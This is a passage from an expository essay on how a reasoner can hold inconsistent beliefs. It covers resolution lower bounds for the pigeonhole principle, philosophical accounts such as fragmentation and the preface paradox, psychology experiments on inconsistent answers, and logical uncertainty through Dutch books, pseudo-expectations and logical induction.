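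If each belief has at most k literals, the Prover can win exactly when some resolution refutation has width at most k, meaning that each of its clauses has at most k literals.

If there is such a refutation, the Prover follows it backwards from the empty clause. At each stage, the record makes the current clause false. The Prover asks about the variable resolved on to derive that clause. Either answer makes one of the clause's two premises false, so the Prover moves to that premise and erases every value not needed to make it false. The record never holds more than k + 1 values, and the path ends at an original belief that the recorded answers make false.

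If there is no such refutation, consider the clauses that resolution can derive without ever exceeding k literals. The Adversary answers so that the record never makes any of them false. Suppose the Prover asks about x and neither answer is safe. Then answering "false" would make one of these clauses, "E or x", false, and answering "true" would make another, "F or not x", false. The record must already make "E or F" false. Since the record has at most k values, "E or F" has at most k literals and is also one of the derivable clauses. But the Adversary has kept all of those from becoming false, so a safe answer always exists.

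To apply the theorem to the pigeonhole principle, Atserias and Dalmau split each pigeon clause into clauses of at most three literals, using extra variables that mean "pigeon i is in one of the first j holes". Each variable concerns only one pigeon's hole, so a record with room for n values involves at most n pigeons at a time. The Adversary imagines each of these pigeons in a separate hole and answers accordingly. When the Prover asks about a new pigeon, at most n − 1 others are in the record, so a hole is free. When the Prover erases everything about a pigeon, its hole becomes available again. The Adversary can go on like this forever, so every refutation contains a clause with at least n literals.

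A similar argument works for the original list of beliefs and any sound rules. If the premises of each step mention at most n pigeons in total, then every conclusion is true whenever the pigeons it mentions are in separate holes. The original beliefs have this property. To check that a new conclusion has it too, we can put the pigeons it mentions in any separate holes, then put any other pigeons its premises mention in holes that are still empty. There are enough holes for all of them. The premises are true in this arrangement and the rule is sound, so the conclusion is true.

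A sentence and its negation can't both be true in the same arrangement, so this reasoner never derives both, however many steps it takes. The first section explained that the beliefs about any n pigeons are consistent. This argument also shows that the reasoner never derives a contradiction even when it carries conclusions from one group of pigeons to another. In the refutation for three pigeons and two holes, line 14 is the first step to exceed the limit. It involves all three pigeons because it combines a belief about pigeons 1 and 3 with a conclusion about pigeons 1 and 2.

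Limited memory has a similar effect. Atserias and Dalmau consider a reasoner that works on a blackboard, where it can copy out an original belief, resolve two clauses already there, or erase a clause. If every belief has at most r literals, the blackboard needs room for at least the minimum width minus r clauses to complete a refutation. The three-literal version with 100 holes therefore requires room for at least 97 clauses, and a reasoner with room for only 96 can't derive the contradiction in any number of steps.

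Locally consistent beliefs can still have a short refutation. Atserias and Dalmau give the example of n objects in a line, with the belief that between any two of them there is a third. This is impossible for a finite number of objects, but a reasoner that considers only a few at a time can always imagine that between two of them there is an object it has not yet considered. In the three-literal version, every refutation has width at least n/3, but some have only on the order of n³ lines because resolution can eliminate the objects one at a time. With 300 objects, that is about 27 million lines if we ignore the constant, which is easy for a computer that can handle wide clauses.

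### How the guarantees differ

| | Step budget | Feasible numbers | At most n pigeons at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reasoner avoids | deriving a sentence and its negation | proving a false statement of arithmetic | deriving a sentence and its negation |
| How long the protection lasts | until the total number of lines approaches L | until the proof is too long or complicated for the size of θ | forever |
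| Rules it allows | rules for which L is large | ordinary logic and arithmetic, with "feasible" kept out of induction | any sound rules |

Only the theorem about feasible numbers guarantees that short proofs reach true conclusions, and it can do so because the false beliefs are all about feasibility, which the conclusions don't mention. The other axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, which are true. The argument about geography and pigeons works in the same way. If the geographical beliefs are true, every geographical conclusion with a proof of fewer than L lines is true too. The pigeonhole beliefs can't be divided like this, because they are all about which pigeons are in which holes, and any of them could be the false one.

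Learning a new rule can remove some of these guarantees and leave others in place. If a reasoner learns to count, the step budget no longer protects it, because L becomes small. But counting will not lead it to a contradiction if it still considers at most n pigeons at once. It can prove that any n pigeons fill all n holes, but a contradiction requires one more pigeon. If the reasoner extends induction to feasibility, it can derive a contradiction in a few lines, so Parikh's theorem no longer protects it.

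The guarantees also differ in how much we must know about the source of the inconsistency. We can keep "feasible" out of induction only if we already suspect that word, and we can stop at n pigeons only if we know the number of holes. The step-budget lemma applies wherever the contradiction lies, but to use it we need a lower bound on L for the reasoner's whole set of beliefs.

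## Does proof length explain how people live with inconsistent beliefs?

Philosophers and psychologists have several explanations of how a person can hold inconsistent beliefs without believing everything, and some of these don't depend on the length of a refutation. The explanations differ over whether people fail to notice the contradiction, keep the beliefs apart, or notice it and hold the beliefs anyway.

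### Why the standard model fails

In Hintikka's possible-worlds model, anyone with inconsistent beliefs believes everything. In the simplified version that Klassen describes, each world is an assignment of truth values, and the 561 beliefs about 11 pigeons and 10 holes rule out every world. No world is then left in which a sentence could be false, so every sentence counts as believed.

Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who defends the model, denies that anyone is in this position. As Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Stalnaker takes a belief to be a state that a person is in, under good conditions, only if the world is a certain way. An impossible proposition matches no way the world could be, so nobody believes one. The model therefore allows only people who believe everything or people whose beliefs are never inconsistent,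 and neither seems to describe real people.

We cannot require people to respect every obvious inference without also requiring them to respect some that are far from obvious, because obvious steps can be chained together. Suppose a person believes whatever follows from their beliefs by one resolution step. Someone with the nine beliefs about three pigeons and two holes then believes line 10 of the refutation in the first section, and therefore line 11, and so on down to the empty clause. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the same point about degrees of confidence. If we are always at least as confident of an obvious consequence as of the sentence it follows from, then we are at least as confident of the last sentence in any chain of such consequences as of the first, however long the chain.

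A limit on the total number of steps can keep an agent from reaching a distant conclusion even when each inference is easy. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) turns this idea into a test. A formal theory of knowledge passes if, whenever "the agent knows F" is a theorem, F has a proof of size at most polynomial in the size of that theorem. The standard theories fail unless NP = coNP. In these theories the agent knows every theorem, and "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F, so passing would require a polynomial-size proof of every truth of propositional logic.

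Artemov and Kuznets blame the way the standard theories express knowledge. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't help anyone know that it is true, whereas a computer's proof of the Four Colour Theorem contains enough information for someone else to check it. If a statement that an agent knows F has to include the agent's reasons, it can be much longer than F, so a long proof of F no longer fails the test.

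### Explanations from limited computation

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that a rational agent has to make some, but not all, of the sound inferences available to it and remove some, but not all, of its inconsistencies. *Do Whales Have Hair?* (Sommer and Lombrozo, 2025) cites Cherniak for the claim that checking all of one's beliefs for consistency is computationally intractable. According to Elga and Rayo's summary, Cherniak argued in an earlier article that a creature with a memory like ours needs a small short-term store that it can search quickly, and that it can check consistency only among the beliefs it has brought there.

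This account leaves open which inferences an agent must be able to make. Cherniak ranks inferences by how feasible they are, and the ranking may differ between creatures. Simon Evnine objects in *The Universality of Logic* that all rational creatures share some logical abilities, so a creature that found those too difficult would not be rational. A limit on the number of steps is compatible with this objection, because a reasoner may be able to make every basic kind of inference and still run out of steps when it has to make a great many of them.

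Klassen tries to make such limits precise with levels of belief, which grade each sentence by the effort needed to reach it. In one example, a person reasons, "If I had an older brother, I would know about it, so I don't have one." A logically omniscient agent might need arbitrarily long reasoning to find out that it does not know of a brother. Klassen suggests that people usually mean a brother would be obvious to them, so a moment's thought settles the question.

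People may reason about consistency in the same way, assuming that if their beliefs contradicted one another, they would have noticed. The lower bounds show when this inference fails. With 10,000 holes, the contradiction would not be obvious to a reasoner limited to resolution, so failing to notice it is no evidence that the beliefs are consistent. Whether this holds for people depends on what counts as effort for them, and Klassen concedes that we still need a measure of effort that better describes human performance.

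Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, proposes that we describe what people know by the infinite families of questions they can answer quickly. Stalnaker had pointed out that most people can easily confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content. Aaronson attributes this difference to the families the questions belong to. People know a fast method for multiplying any two numbers, but not one for factoring every number.

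The proposal avoids omniscience even if an agent knows every method that sensible rules can build from the methods it already knows. For example, someone who can compute two functions efficiently can also compute one and then apply the other to the result. Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that a short list of such rules generates exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. The rules don't generate most functions, so an agent that can compute all the functions they do generate still doesn't know how to compute the rest.

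One of Aaronson's three objections to the proposal is that it replaces one problem with another, since we still have to explain how someone who can already compute every function in a class could learn a new algorithm. Another is that a single question belongs to many families. Deciding whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) is hard if we treat it as a question about large numbers in general, but easy if we notice that the number ends in 0. How hard a question is for someone therefore depends on whether they know a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it.

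The pigeonhole beliefs fit this description well. Nobody can efficiently decide, in general, whether a list of clauses is inconsistent, but a child can answer questions like whether 10,001 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 10,000 holes. Someone who understands counting will therefore see the contradiction if they recognise that the clauses describe pigeons and holes, and otherwise may never see it.

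Aaronson's remaining objection is that a theory about infinite families strictly implies nothing about a single finite case. For example, perfect play in ordinary chess would take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and so counts as polynomial. He replies that experience justifies treating growth rates as explanatory until someone shows that the constants are unreasonable. The constants do matter for the pigeonhole bounds, which are very weak for 100 holes, so we would need a bound for a person's actual set of beliefs, not just a growth rate.

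### Beliefs kept in compartments

Stalnaker explains inconsistent beliefs by dividing the mind into fragments. A person may be in two belief states, or fragments, at once, and each guides action in different circumstances. Formally, each fragment has its own set of possible worlds, so it is consistent and contains all the logical consequences of its contents. The person believes a sentence if at least one fragment contains it, and so can believe both A and "not A" without any fragment containing a contradiction.

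Elga and Rayo give an example in which fragments explain more than separate topics would. Two people are trying to complete an English word that ends in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt" and would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT, but only one of them fills in the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent this with a table that lists the information a person can use in each situation. The person who is stuck can use the spelling only when "dreamt" has come up. Elga and Rayo also mention related theories in which what a person believes depends on the question the person is considering.

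Bjerring and Tang object that each fragment is still logically omniscient. If one fragment contains all the axioms and rules of a logical system, it also contains every theorem, however long the proof. So whenever a person fails to see a difficult theorem, a defender of fragmentation must say that the axioms or rules are split across fragments, even if the person has them all on one page.

The same difficulty arises with the pigeonhole beliefs. Since any 560 of the 561 are consistent, a person could hold all 561 by keeping one in a separate fragment. But the large fragment would also contain every consequence of its 560 beliefs, including that the remaining belief is false. With 10,000 holes, deriving the corresponding consequence by resolution would take more than 10¹⁴³ lines.

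Dividing beliefs into smaller fragments keeps a person from believing everything, but it still gives them beliefs that they could never work out. Suppose one fragment has only the beliefs about 10,000 of the 10,001 pigeons. Those pigeons would fill all 10,000 holes, so the fragment contains the belief that at least one of them is in hole 1. Deriving this by resolution takes more than 10¹³⁹ lines, because a shorter derivation could be repeated for every hole and would then refute the full list in fewer lines than a refutation requires.

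Elga and Rayo's version is more flexible. As a person's attention shifts, successive batches of obvious information become available, and a train of thought moves through them. The number of shifts the person has time for then limits their reasoning much as a step budget would. Bjerring and Tang argue that their objection still applies to this version.

Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that a chess player who walks into checkmate in two moves often knew every relevant fact about the position. Such a player can usually combine two or three of the facts but not seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that explains the difference. Proof length offers an explanation, since combining eight facts takes at least seven steps if each step joins two. But Schwarz warns that people also fail to use what they know because they have stored it in an unsuitable form or cannot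 find it, and counting steps would not account for either problem.

### Contradictions that people know about

In 1965 David Makinson described an author who has good reason to believe every statement in their new book. The author has found mistakes in all of their similar earlier books, so they write in the preface that this one must contain a mistake too. The author knows that the statements and the preface cannot all be true, yet it seems reasonable to believe each of them.

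We can write this preface paradox as a belief set. If the book makes 560 claims, the author accepts 560 one-literal clauses and the clause "claim 1 is false or claim 2 is false or … or claim 560 is false". That makes 561 beliefs, the same number as for 11 pigeons and 10 holes. The set is also minimally inconsistent, because dropping any one belief leaves a set that could all be true. In both cases, each belief looks sound by itself, but they cannot all be true together.

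The refutations differ greatly in length. Resolving the preface with claim 1 removes "claim 1 is false" from it, and 559 more steps remove the rest. With the 561 beliefs and 560 steps, this refutation has 1,121 lines, the minimum for any minimally inconsistent set of 561 beliefs.

| Number of beliefs | Shortest refutation of the preface set | Shortest refutation of the pigeonhole set |
|---|---|---|
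| 561 | 1,121 lines | between 1,121 and 33,841 lines |
| about 5 × 10¹¹ (10,000 holes) | about 10¹² lines | more than 10¹⁴³ lines |

The author can see the conflict without working through 1,121 lines, because the preface is about the book as a whole. So the length of the refutation cannot explain why the author doesn't believe everything.

One response is that a person can be rational without believing every consequence of their beliefs. Graham Priest argues for this using the preface in *What's So Bad About Contradictions?* (1998). The preface's author believes each claim but does not believe the single sentence that joins them all with "and", so never believes an outright contradiction. This is plausible because small doubts add up. If each of 560 claims independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 57 per cent.

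According to Littlejohn (2024), Jonathan Adler and Sharon Ryan don't accept that the author is being reasonable. If they are right, the author should give up either the preface or full belief in some of the claims. That would change our verdict on the author, but it would not explain how actual authors carry on after writing such a preface.

Gilbert Harman separates logic, which is about what follows from what, from reasoning, which is about when to change one's mind. When a conclusion follows from my beliefs, I may accept it, give up one of the beliefs, or leave the matter alone. Harman still holds that "One has a reason to avoid believing things one recognizes to be inconsistent", as quoted in *Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents* (Gogoladze, 2016). That reason can be outweighed, though, and to become consistent the preface writer would have to give up a well-supported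 belief without knowing which one is wrong.

Gogoladze found a similar difficulty when building a logic for agents that correct their beliefs after noticing a contradiction. In the first version, an agent's beliefs were a finite list of sentences, all equally plausible. The agent had no basis for choosing one correction over another, so it could keep dropping a belief and adding it back. Gogoladze solved this by storing the evidence separately and computing the beliefs from it.

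A reasoner that discovers the pigeonhole contradiction is in the same position as the author in the preface paradox. If its 561 beliefs are equally suspect, each may have only about a 1 in 561 chance of being false, and keeping them all for everyday use may be better than dropping one at random.

The reasoner can also limit the damage by using few premises in each argument. Suppose every argument starts from the original beliefs and uses at most 280 of them. Any two arguments then use at most 560 beliefs between them, and those beliefs are consistent, so the two conclusions cannot contradict each other. This is true for both the preface and the pigeonhole beliefs, however many steps each argument takes and whatever sound rules it uses. Because the limit is on the number of premises, it works even when the reasoner knows about the contradiction and could easily derive it, but it does not prevent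 false conclusions.

### Rejecting explosion

Priest also rejects explosion, the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. He points out that the rule is newer than logic. In Aristotle's system, "some men are mortals" and "no mortals are men" do not imply "all men are men", although they contradict each other. The earliest defender of explosion Priest knows of is William of Soissons, in twelfth-century Paris, and the rule became standard only after George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed modern logic in the nineteenth century.

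Logics without explosion are called paraconsistent. In the one that Priest describes, a sentence may be true, false, both or neither. "Not P" is true exactly when P is false, and false exactly when P is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true. If "pigeon 1 is in hole A" is both true and false, then it and its negation are both true. "The moon is made of cheese" may still be false and not true, so it does not follow from those two sentences.

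A reasoner whose beliefs are clauses can infer very little in this logic, because a clause follows from a list of clauses only if it contains all the literals of some clause on the list. Suppose no belief has all its literals in a clause C. Then we can make every literal in C untrue and every other literal true, since a variable and its negation may both be true or both be untrue. Each belief has a literal outside C, so every belief is true while C is not, and so C does not follow from them. The 561 pigeonhole beliefs therefore never lead to a contradiction, but they also lead to nothing else of interest, because almost every step of resolution is invalid.

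Priest notes that the logic does not allow us to infer q from p and "not p or q". Under this logic, someone who believes that pigeon 1 is in hole A or hole B, and learns that it is not in A, could not conclude that it is in B. Klassen recounts that Hector Levesque proposed a similar logic as a model of what people explicitly believe and later criticised it for being too weak in this kind of case. People make such inferences, so the logic can't be a complete account of how they reason.

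Priest claims more broadly that some contradictions are true and that it is rational to believe them. His main example is the liar sentence, which says of itself that it is not true. This view fits someone who has examined a contradiction and decided to accept it better than it fits someone who would want to fix the contradiction if they noticed it. Gogoladze objects that paraconsistent logics do not distinguish between these two cases.

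### What people do in experiments

Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to show that anyone believes two inconsistent things at the same time. In 2012 Michael Wood and colleagues reported that people who agreed more with the theory that Princess Diana was murdered also agreed more with the theory that she faked her own death. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues found in 2023 that this correlation came almost entirely from people who rejected both theories. Sommer and Lombrozo also set aside studies in which people give different answers to the same question about an obscure quantity, because those answers may be guesses.

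Sommer and Lombrozo's own experiments used ordinary general knowledge. In one set of questions, they asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. In the first experiment, 500 adults in the United States each answered one of four sets of three questions. The questions that pointed to the consistent answer came first for some people and last for the others. People could also answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set with that answer as inconsistent.

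| | Helpful questions first | Helpful questions last |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 8% | 20.5% |
| Chose to revise an answer afterwards | 10.7% | 23% |

People saw their three answers together before deciding whether to revise. Those whose answers were inconsistent were more likely to revise, and about 70 per cent of everyone who revised changed an answer that was responsible for an inconsistency.

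The second experiment, with 274 people, tested whether inconsistent answers reflected real beliefs or a changed reading of the questions. Each person answered one ordinary set, like those in the first experiment, and one ambiguous set, such as "Do all ducks lay eggs?", "Do male ducks lay eggs?" and "Are male ducks considered ducks?" Someone who answers yes, no and yes has probably taken the first question to be about kinds of duck. The answers were inconsistent in 21.9 per cent of the ordinary sets and 37.7 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Among people who answered inconsistently, 42 per cent blamed their own answers in the ordinary sets, compared with 8 per cent in the ambiguous sets.

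Only 8 per cent of the people in the second experiment met every condition for a real inconsistency: they gave inconsistent answers to an ordinary set, wanted to revise them, and said that an original answer was wrong. Sommer and Lombrozo regard this as a highly conservative estimate. But the questions were designed to produce contradictions, so we can't infer from it how common inconsistency is among people's beliefs in general.

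These contradictions have about the shortest proofs possible. Refuting "whales are mammals", "whales are not mammals or whales have hair" and "whales do not have hair" takes five lines, the same number as for two pigeons and one hole. People missed the inconsistency because they had not thought of the three beliefs together, and just changing the order of the questions made it less common. So Cherniak's point about memory, rather than proof length, explains the result.

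The refutation is short, but finding the three beliefs it needs is hard. Someone with 10,000 beliefs has about 1.7 × 10¹¹ sets of three, and checking one set a second would take more than 5,000 years. Even experts who are looking for errors can miss one for years. Frege published his axioms for arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell didn't find a contradiction in them until 1902, although deriving it takes only a few lines.

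Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragmentation explains their result, because all three questions in a set concern the same topic. They say it is unclear what fragments add to the explanation if they are small enough to separate "whales are mammals" from "all mammals have hair". They also accept that fragmentation theories are too undeveloped to make firm predictions about such questions. Elga and Rayo's table, in which the available information depends on what has just come up, could naturally describe the effect of question order.

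In other studies, people see all the statements and judge whether they are consistent. Sommer and Lombrozo cite 2004 work by Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues, who found that people make systematic errors at this task, so having all the statements in view is not always enough to judge them correctly. People also do not always revise inconsistent beliefs unprompted. In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev assigned 575 people to three conditions and found that thought experiments led them to inconsistent beliefs that they did not spontaneously revise.

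None of this directly tests whether longer refutations make contradictions harder to notice. An experiment could give people lists that match in the number and length of their statements and differ only in the length of their shortest refutation. Comparing the preface and pigeonhole sets would not be a fair test, because their statements differ in length and people can solve the pigeonhole problem by counting.

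### Pointing out the contradiction

The explanations predict different responses when someone points out the contradiction. If the beliefs were merely scattered in memory, putting them side by side should be enough to prompt a correction, as it was with the whales. In the second experiment, 97 per cent of the revisions by people with inconsistent answers to the ordinary sets were towards consistency. But the preface writer already knows about the contradiction and has no reason to change anything, and someone who agrees with Priest about the liar sentence may think there is nothing to correct.

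When proof length is the obstacle, nobody can show the reasoner the contradiction in steps it can follow. Someone who can count could tell a reasoner limited to resolution that its beliefs about 10,000 holes are inconsistent, but the reasoner would have to take this on trust. It would not help the reasoner to see all its beliefs together, have a better memory, or be more willing to reconsider.

It is hard to find a clear example of people living with inconsistent beliefs because the contradiction takes too long to prove. The pigeonhole beliefs are not one, because people can find the contradiction by counting, and nobody has proved that any family of contradictions needs refutations of more than polynomial length in ordinary textbook logic. The random sets of clauses in the section on finding contradictions come closer, because no familiar idea reveals their contradictions in a few lines.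 But a person's beliefs about politics or their family are not random clauses, and the contradictions people have found in such beliefs are ones with refutations short enough to find.

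## What probabilities should a reasoner assign before it finds the contradiction?

A reasoner that has not found a contradiction in its beliefs can still estimate how likely it is that one exists. Someone who wonders whether the beliefs about 10,000 holes are consistent already has all the information needed to answer, and lacks only the time to work it out. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about a coin toss, because thinking alone cannot reveal how a coin landed.

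### Why ordinary probability theory gives no guidance

Probabilities are coherent if logical truths have probability 1 and the probability of "A or B" equals the probability of A plus that of B whenever A and B are mutually exclusive. So whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating anything.

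For beliefs written as clauses, a reasoner is coherent if its probabilities come from a single distribution over truth assignments. Every assignment makes at least one of the 561 beliefs about 11 pigeons and 10 holes false, so the probabilities that each belief is false must add up to at least 1. A coherent reasoner can still be nearly certain of each belief. Because the set is minimally inconsistent, each belief has an assignment that makes only that belief false. If the reasoner gives 561 such assignments, one for each belief, equal probability, then each belief has probability 560/561, or about 99.8 per cent.

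Those probabilities are sensible for someone who knows that the list is inconsistent, but they don't help a reasoner that doesn't know this yet. Such a reasoner may be certain of all 561 beliefs and want to know how probable some other sentence A is, given those beliefs. The textbook formula divides the probability that A and all the beliefs are true by the probability that all the beliefs are true, which gives 0/0.

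The usual defence of coherence, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a reasoner with incoherent probabilities will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, the philosopher Ellery Eells found this standard too strict, because a bookmaker can exploit the reasoner just by knowing a logical fact that it doesn't. Suppose a reasoner limited to resolution thinks the beliefs about 10,000 holes are 99 per cent likely to be consistent. A bookmaker who knows by counting that they are inconsistent could charge it 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they are consistent, and the reasoner would be certain to lose its money.

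### Coherence with what one has worked out

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a person's probabilities need to be coherent only with what that person knows. The person must assign probability 1 to a logical truth once they know it is a logical truth, and must consider B at least as probable as A once they have seen that A implies B. A Dutch book counts against someone only if the bets lose in every outcome they have not ruled out. In a related proposal from 2004, Haim Gaifman described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to a limited collection of sentences. These probabilities have to respect only the logical connections that the reasoner can establish with its limited resources.

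Daniel Garber also relaxed logical omniscience while keeping coherence, to explain how a scientific theory can gain support when someone discovers that it implies a fact already known. His method gives the sentence "A implies B" a probability of its own. But it still requires the reasoner to be certain of every truth of propositional logic, including the inconsistency of the pigeonhole beliefs.

Hacking's proposal allows a reasoner to be certain of all 561 pigeonhole beliefs. If the reasoner checks any complete assignment against the list, it will soon find a belief that the assignment makes false and rule that assignment out. But at a billion assignments a second, a year of checking rules out only about one in 4 × 10¹⁶ of them. The rest remain possible as far as the reasoner knows.

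Garrabrant and colleagues point out that proposals of this kind leave open what the probabilities should be before the reasoner has proved the relevant implication. A reasoner limited to resolution will never refute the beliefs about 10,000 holes. Under Hacking's rule, it can set the probability that they are consistent at 1, 50 or 99 per cent, with no reason to prefer any of these.

### Eleven bets on one hole

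One natural way to choose probabilities is to imagine placing any ten of the 11 pigeons at random in the ten holes, one per hole, with every arrangement equally likely. Whichever ten are chosen, each has a probability of 1/10 of being in any given hole. Two given pigeons are in two given holes, respectively, with probability 1/90, and three are in three given holes with probability 1/720.

These probabilities are the same whichever ten pigeons we pick, so different groups agree wherever they overlap. Each of the 561 beliefs concerns at most two pigeons and has probability 1. A reasoner that never considers more than ten pigeons at once will find no inconsistency, just as the Prover never catches the Adversary in the game with limited records.

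For each of the 11 pigeons, a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays 1 if that pigeon is in hole 1. The reasoner considers 0.10 a fair price for each ticket and buys all 11 for 1.10. If no two pigeons share the hole, at most one ticket pays, so the reasoner loses at least 0.10.

The pigeons might share the hole, since at least one of the 561 beliefs is false, but the bookmaker can protect against this too. The reasoner gives probability 0 to pigeons 1 and 2 both being in hole 1, so it expects to lose nothing by giving away a ticket that pays 1 if they are. The bookmaker takes one such ticket for each of the 55 pairs of pigeons.

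| Pigeons in hole 1 | Reasoner collects | Reasoner pays out on pairs | Result after spending 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −1.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −3.10 |

If more than four pigeons are in the hole, the reasoner loses even more. It therefore loses money in every arrangement, including those that contradict its beliefs.

With n holes, the fair price is 1/n and the n + 1 tickets for one hole cost (n + 1)/n, so the sure loss is 1/n. If the bookmaker offers the same bets on every hole, the tickets cost n + 1 and return at most n. For 10,000 holes, the bookmaker needs about 100 million tickets on single pigeons and 5 × 10¹¹ on pairs, roughly one for each belief on the list. A resolution refutation of the same beliefs has more than 10¹⁴³ lines. Betting exposes the contradiction quickly because adding up prices is a form of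 counting, which cutting planes proofs also use.

The reasoner can avoid the loss by lowering its price to 1/11, which is the right price if it imagines leaving out one pigeon at random and placing the other ten. But each pigeon then has a hole with probability only 10/11, so the reasoner is no longer certain of any pigeon clause. Each of the 11 pigeon clauses is false with probability 1/11, and these probabilities add up to 1, the minimum that coherence allows.

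### The beliefs of a limited observer

Proof complexity uses pseudo-expectations to formalize probabilities that are consistent locally but not globally. A pseudo-expectation of degree d assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most d in the variables. These numbers behave like averages over a random arrangement that satisfies the reasoner's beliefs, although no such arrangement may exist. The constant 1 gets the number 1, the number for a sum is the sum of the numbers for its terms, and the beliefs all hold on average. Certain polynomials that can never be negative must also get nonnegative numbers.

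Those polynomials depend on the proof system. In Sherali–Adams they are products of literals, such as x(1 − y), which equals 1 if x is true and y is false, and 0 otherwise. Sum-of-squares also includes the squares of all polynomials of degree up to d/2. In each system, a pseudo-expectation of degree d exists exactly when the beliefs have no refutation of degree d.

In their lecture notes on sum-of-squares, Boaz Barak and David Steurer interpret a pseudo-expectation as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. The facts may be completely determined, but an observer limited to low-degree arguments cannot work them out, and the pseudo-expectation describes the remaining uncertainty.

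Randomly placing ten pigeons gives a Sherali–Adams pseudo-expectation of degree 10, because a product of ten literals mentions at most ten pigeons. This fails at degree 11. If xᵢ stands for "pigeon i is in hole 1", then the product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − x₁₁) stands for "hole 1 is empty". Multiplying this out and dropping every term that puts two pigeons in the hole leaves 1 − x₁ − x₂ − … − x₁₁. Its average is 1 − 11/10, so the observer would have to assign a probability of minus 10 per cent to hole 1 being empty.

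This argument has a high degree, but it is short. If each negated variable has its own symbol, we can keep the number of terms polynomial by expanding the product one factor at a time and dropping the unwanted terms as they appear. This is why Garlík and colleagues describe even the version with one extra pigeon as easy for Sherali–Adams.

Sum-of-squares finds the contradiction in degree 2. Let S be the number of pigeons in hole 1, which is x₁ + … + x₁₁.

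1. The square (1 − S)² can't be negative, and it equals 1 − 2S + S².
2. Multiplying out S² gives each x squared, plus products of different x's. Each x² equals x, and each product of two different x's is 0 because two pigeons can't share the hole. So S² = S.
3. The square is therefore equal to 1 − S, so the average of S is at most 1.
4. The same is true of the other nine holes, so on average at most ten pigeons have holes. But the pigeon clauses require at least 11.

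With the random placements, S averages 1.1, so the square averages −0.1. This is the same amount that the reasoner lost on its bets.

Other inconsistent beliefs do fool this observer. Suppose each belief specifies whether the number of true variables among a given three is odd or even. Dima Grigoriev proved in 2001 that refuting some inconsistent sets of this kind with sum-of-squares requires a degree proportional to the number of variables. Below that degree, an observer can be certain of every belief while giving each variable probability 1/2 of being true. Someone who treats the beliefs as equations and adds them, tracking only whether each sum is odd or even, finds the contradiction quickly. So the probabilities that seem reasonable before finding the contradiction depend on the kind of reasoning available, as the length of a refutation does.

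Garlík and colleagues give another example, an impossible matrix equation. They proved that a version written as clauses has no short Sherali–Adams refutations. Their proof uses a pseudo-expectation that would not work for the pigeonhole principle. They consider the matrix beliefs plausibly hard for sum-of-squares as well.

### A market in sentences

A pseudo-expectation describes an observer with a fixed ability, but it doesn't explain how someone should revise their probabilities as they keep thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for this called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market with three parts.

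- **Deductive process.** Each day, a slow but reliable process adds a finite number of proved sentences to a public list.
- **Prices.** Each day, every sentence has a price between 0 and 1 dollar. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- **Traders.** A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. It must work out its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, and the orders must vary continuously with the prices.

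We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of truth values that satisfies all the sentences on the public list so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits the market.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the sentence appears on the public list, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains another 50 cents a day without limit. It risked only what it spent before the sentence was listed. The price must therefore approach a dollar to meet the criterion.

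The criterion is a weaker form of the demand that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner. It answers Eells's objection by ignoring bookmakers who need vast computations to find their bets and requiring protection only against unlimited losses. But a trader can easily find the bet on the 11 tickets for one hole. If there were a new trial each day in which at most one of 11 pigeons ended up in hole 1, and the tickets kept selling for ten cents each, a trader could sell all 11 every day for $1.10 and pay out at most a dollar. The total price must therefore fall to a dollar or less, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time.

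Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion for any deductive process. The algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, adding more each day. It gives each one a limited budget and combines them into a single large trader, with less weight for those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the large trader's orders change continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy a sentence at a low price and sell it at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, but its total gain never reaches a dollar, so none of them can.

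### Trusting a family of pigeonhole statements

Several theorems about a reasoner's trust in theories follow. They assume that the deductive process gradually produces the theorems of a consistent theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic.

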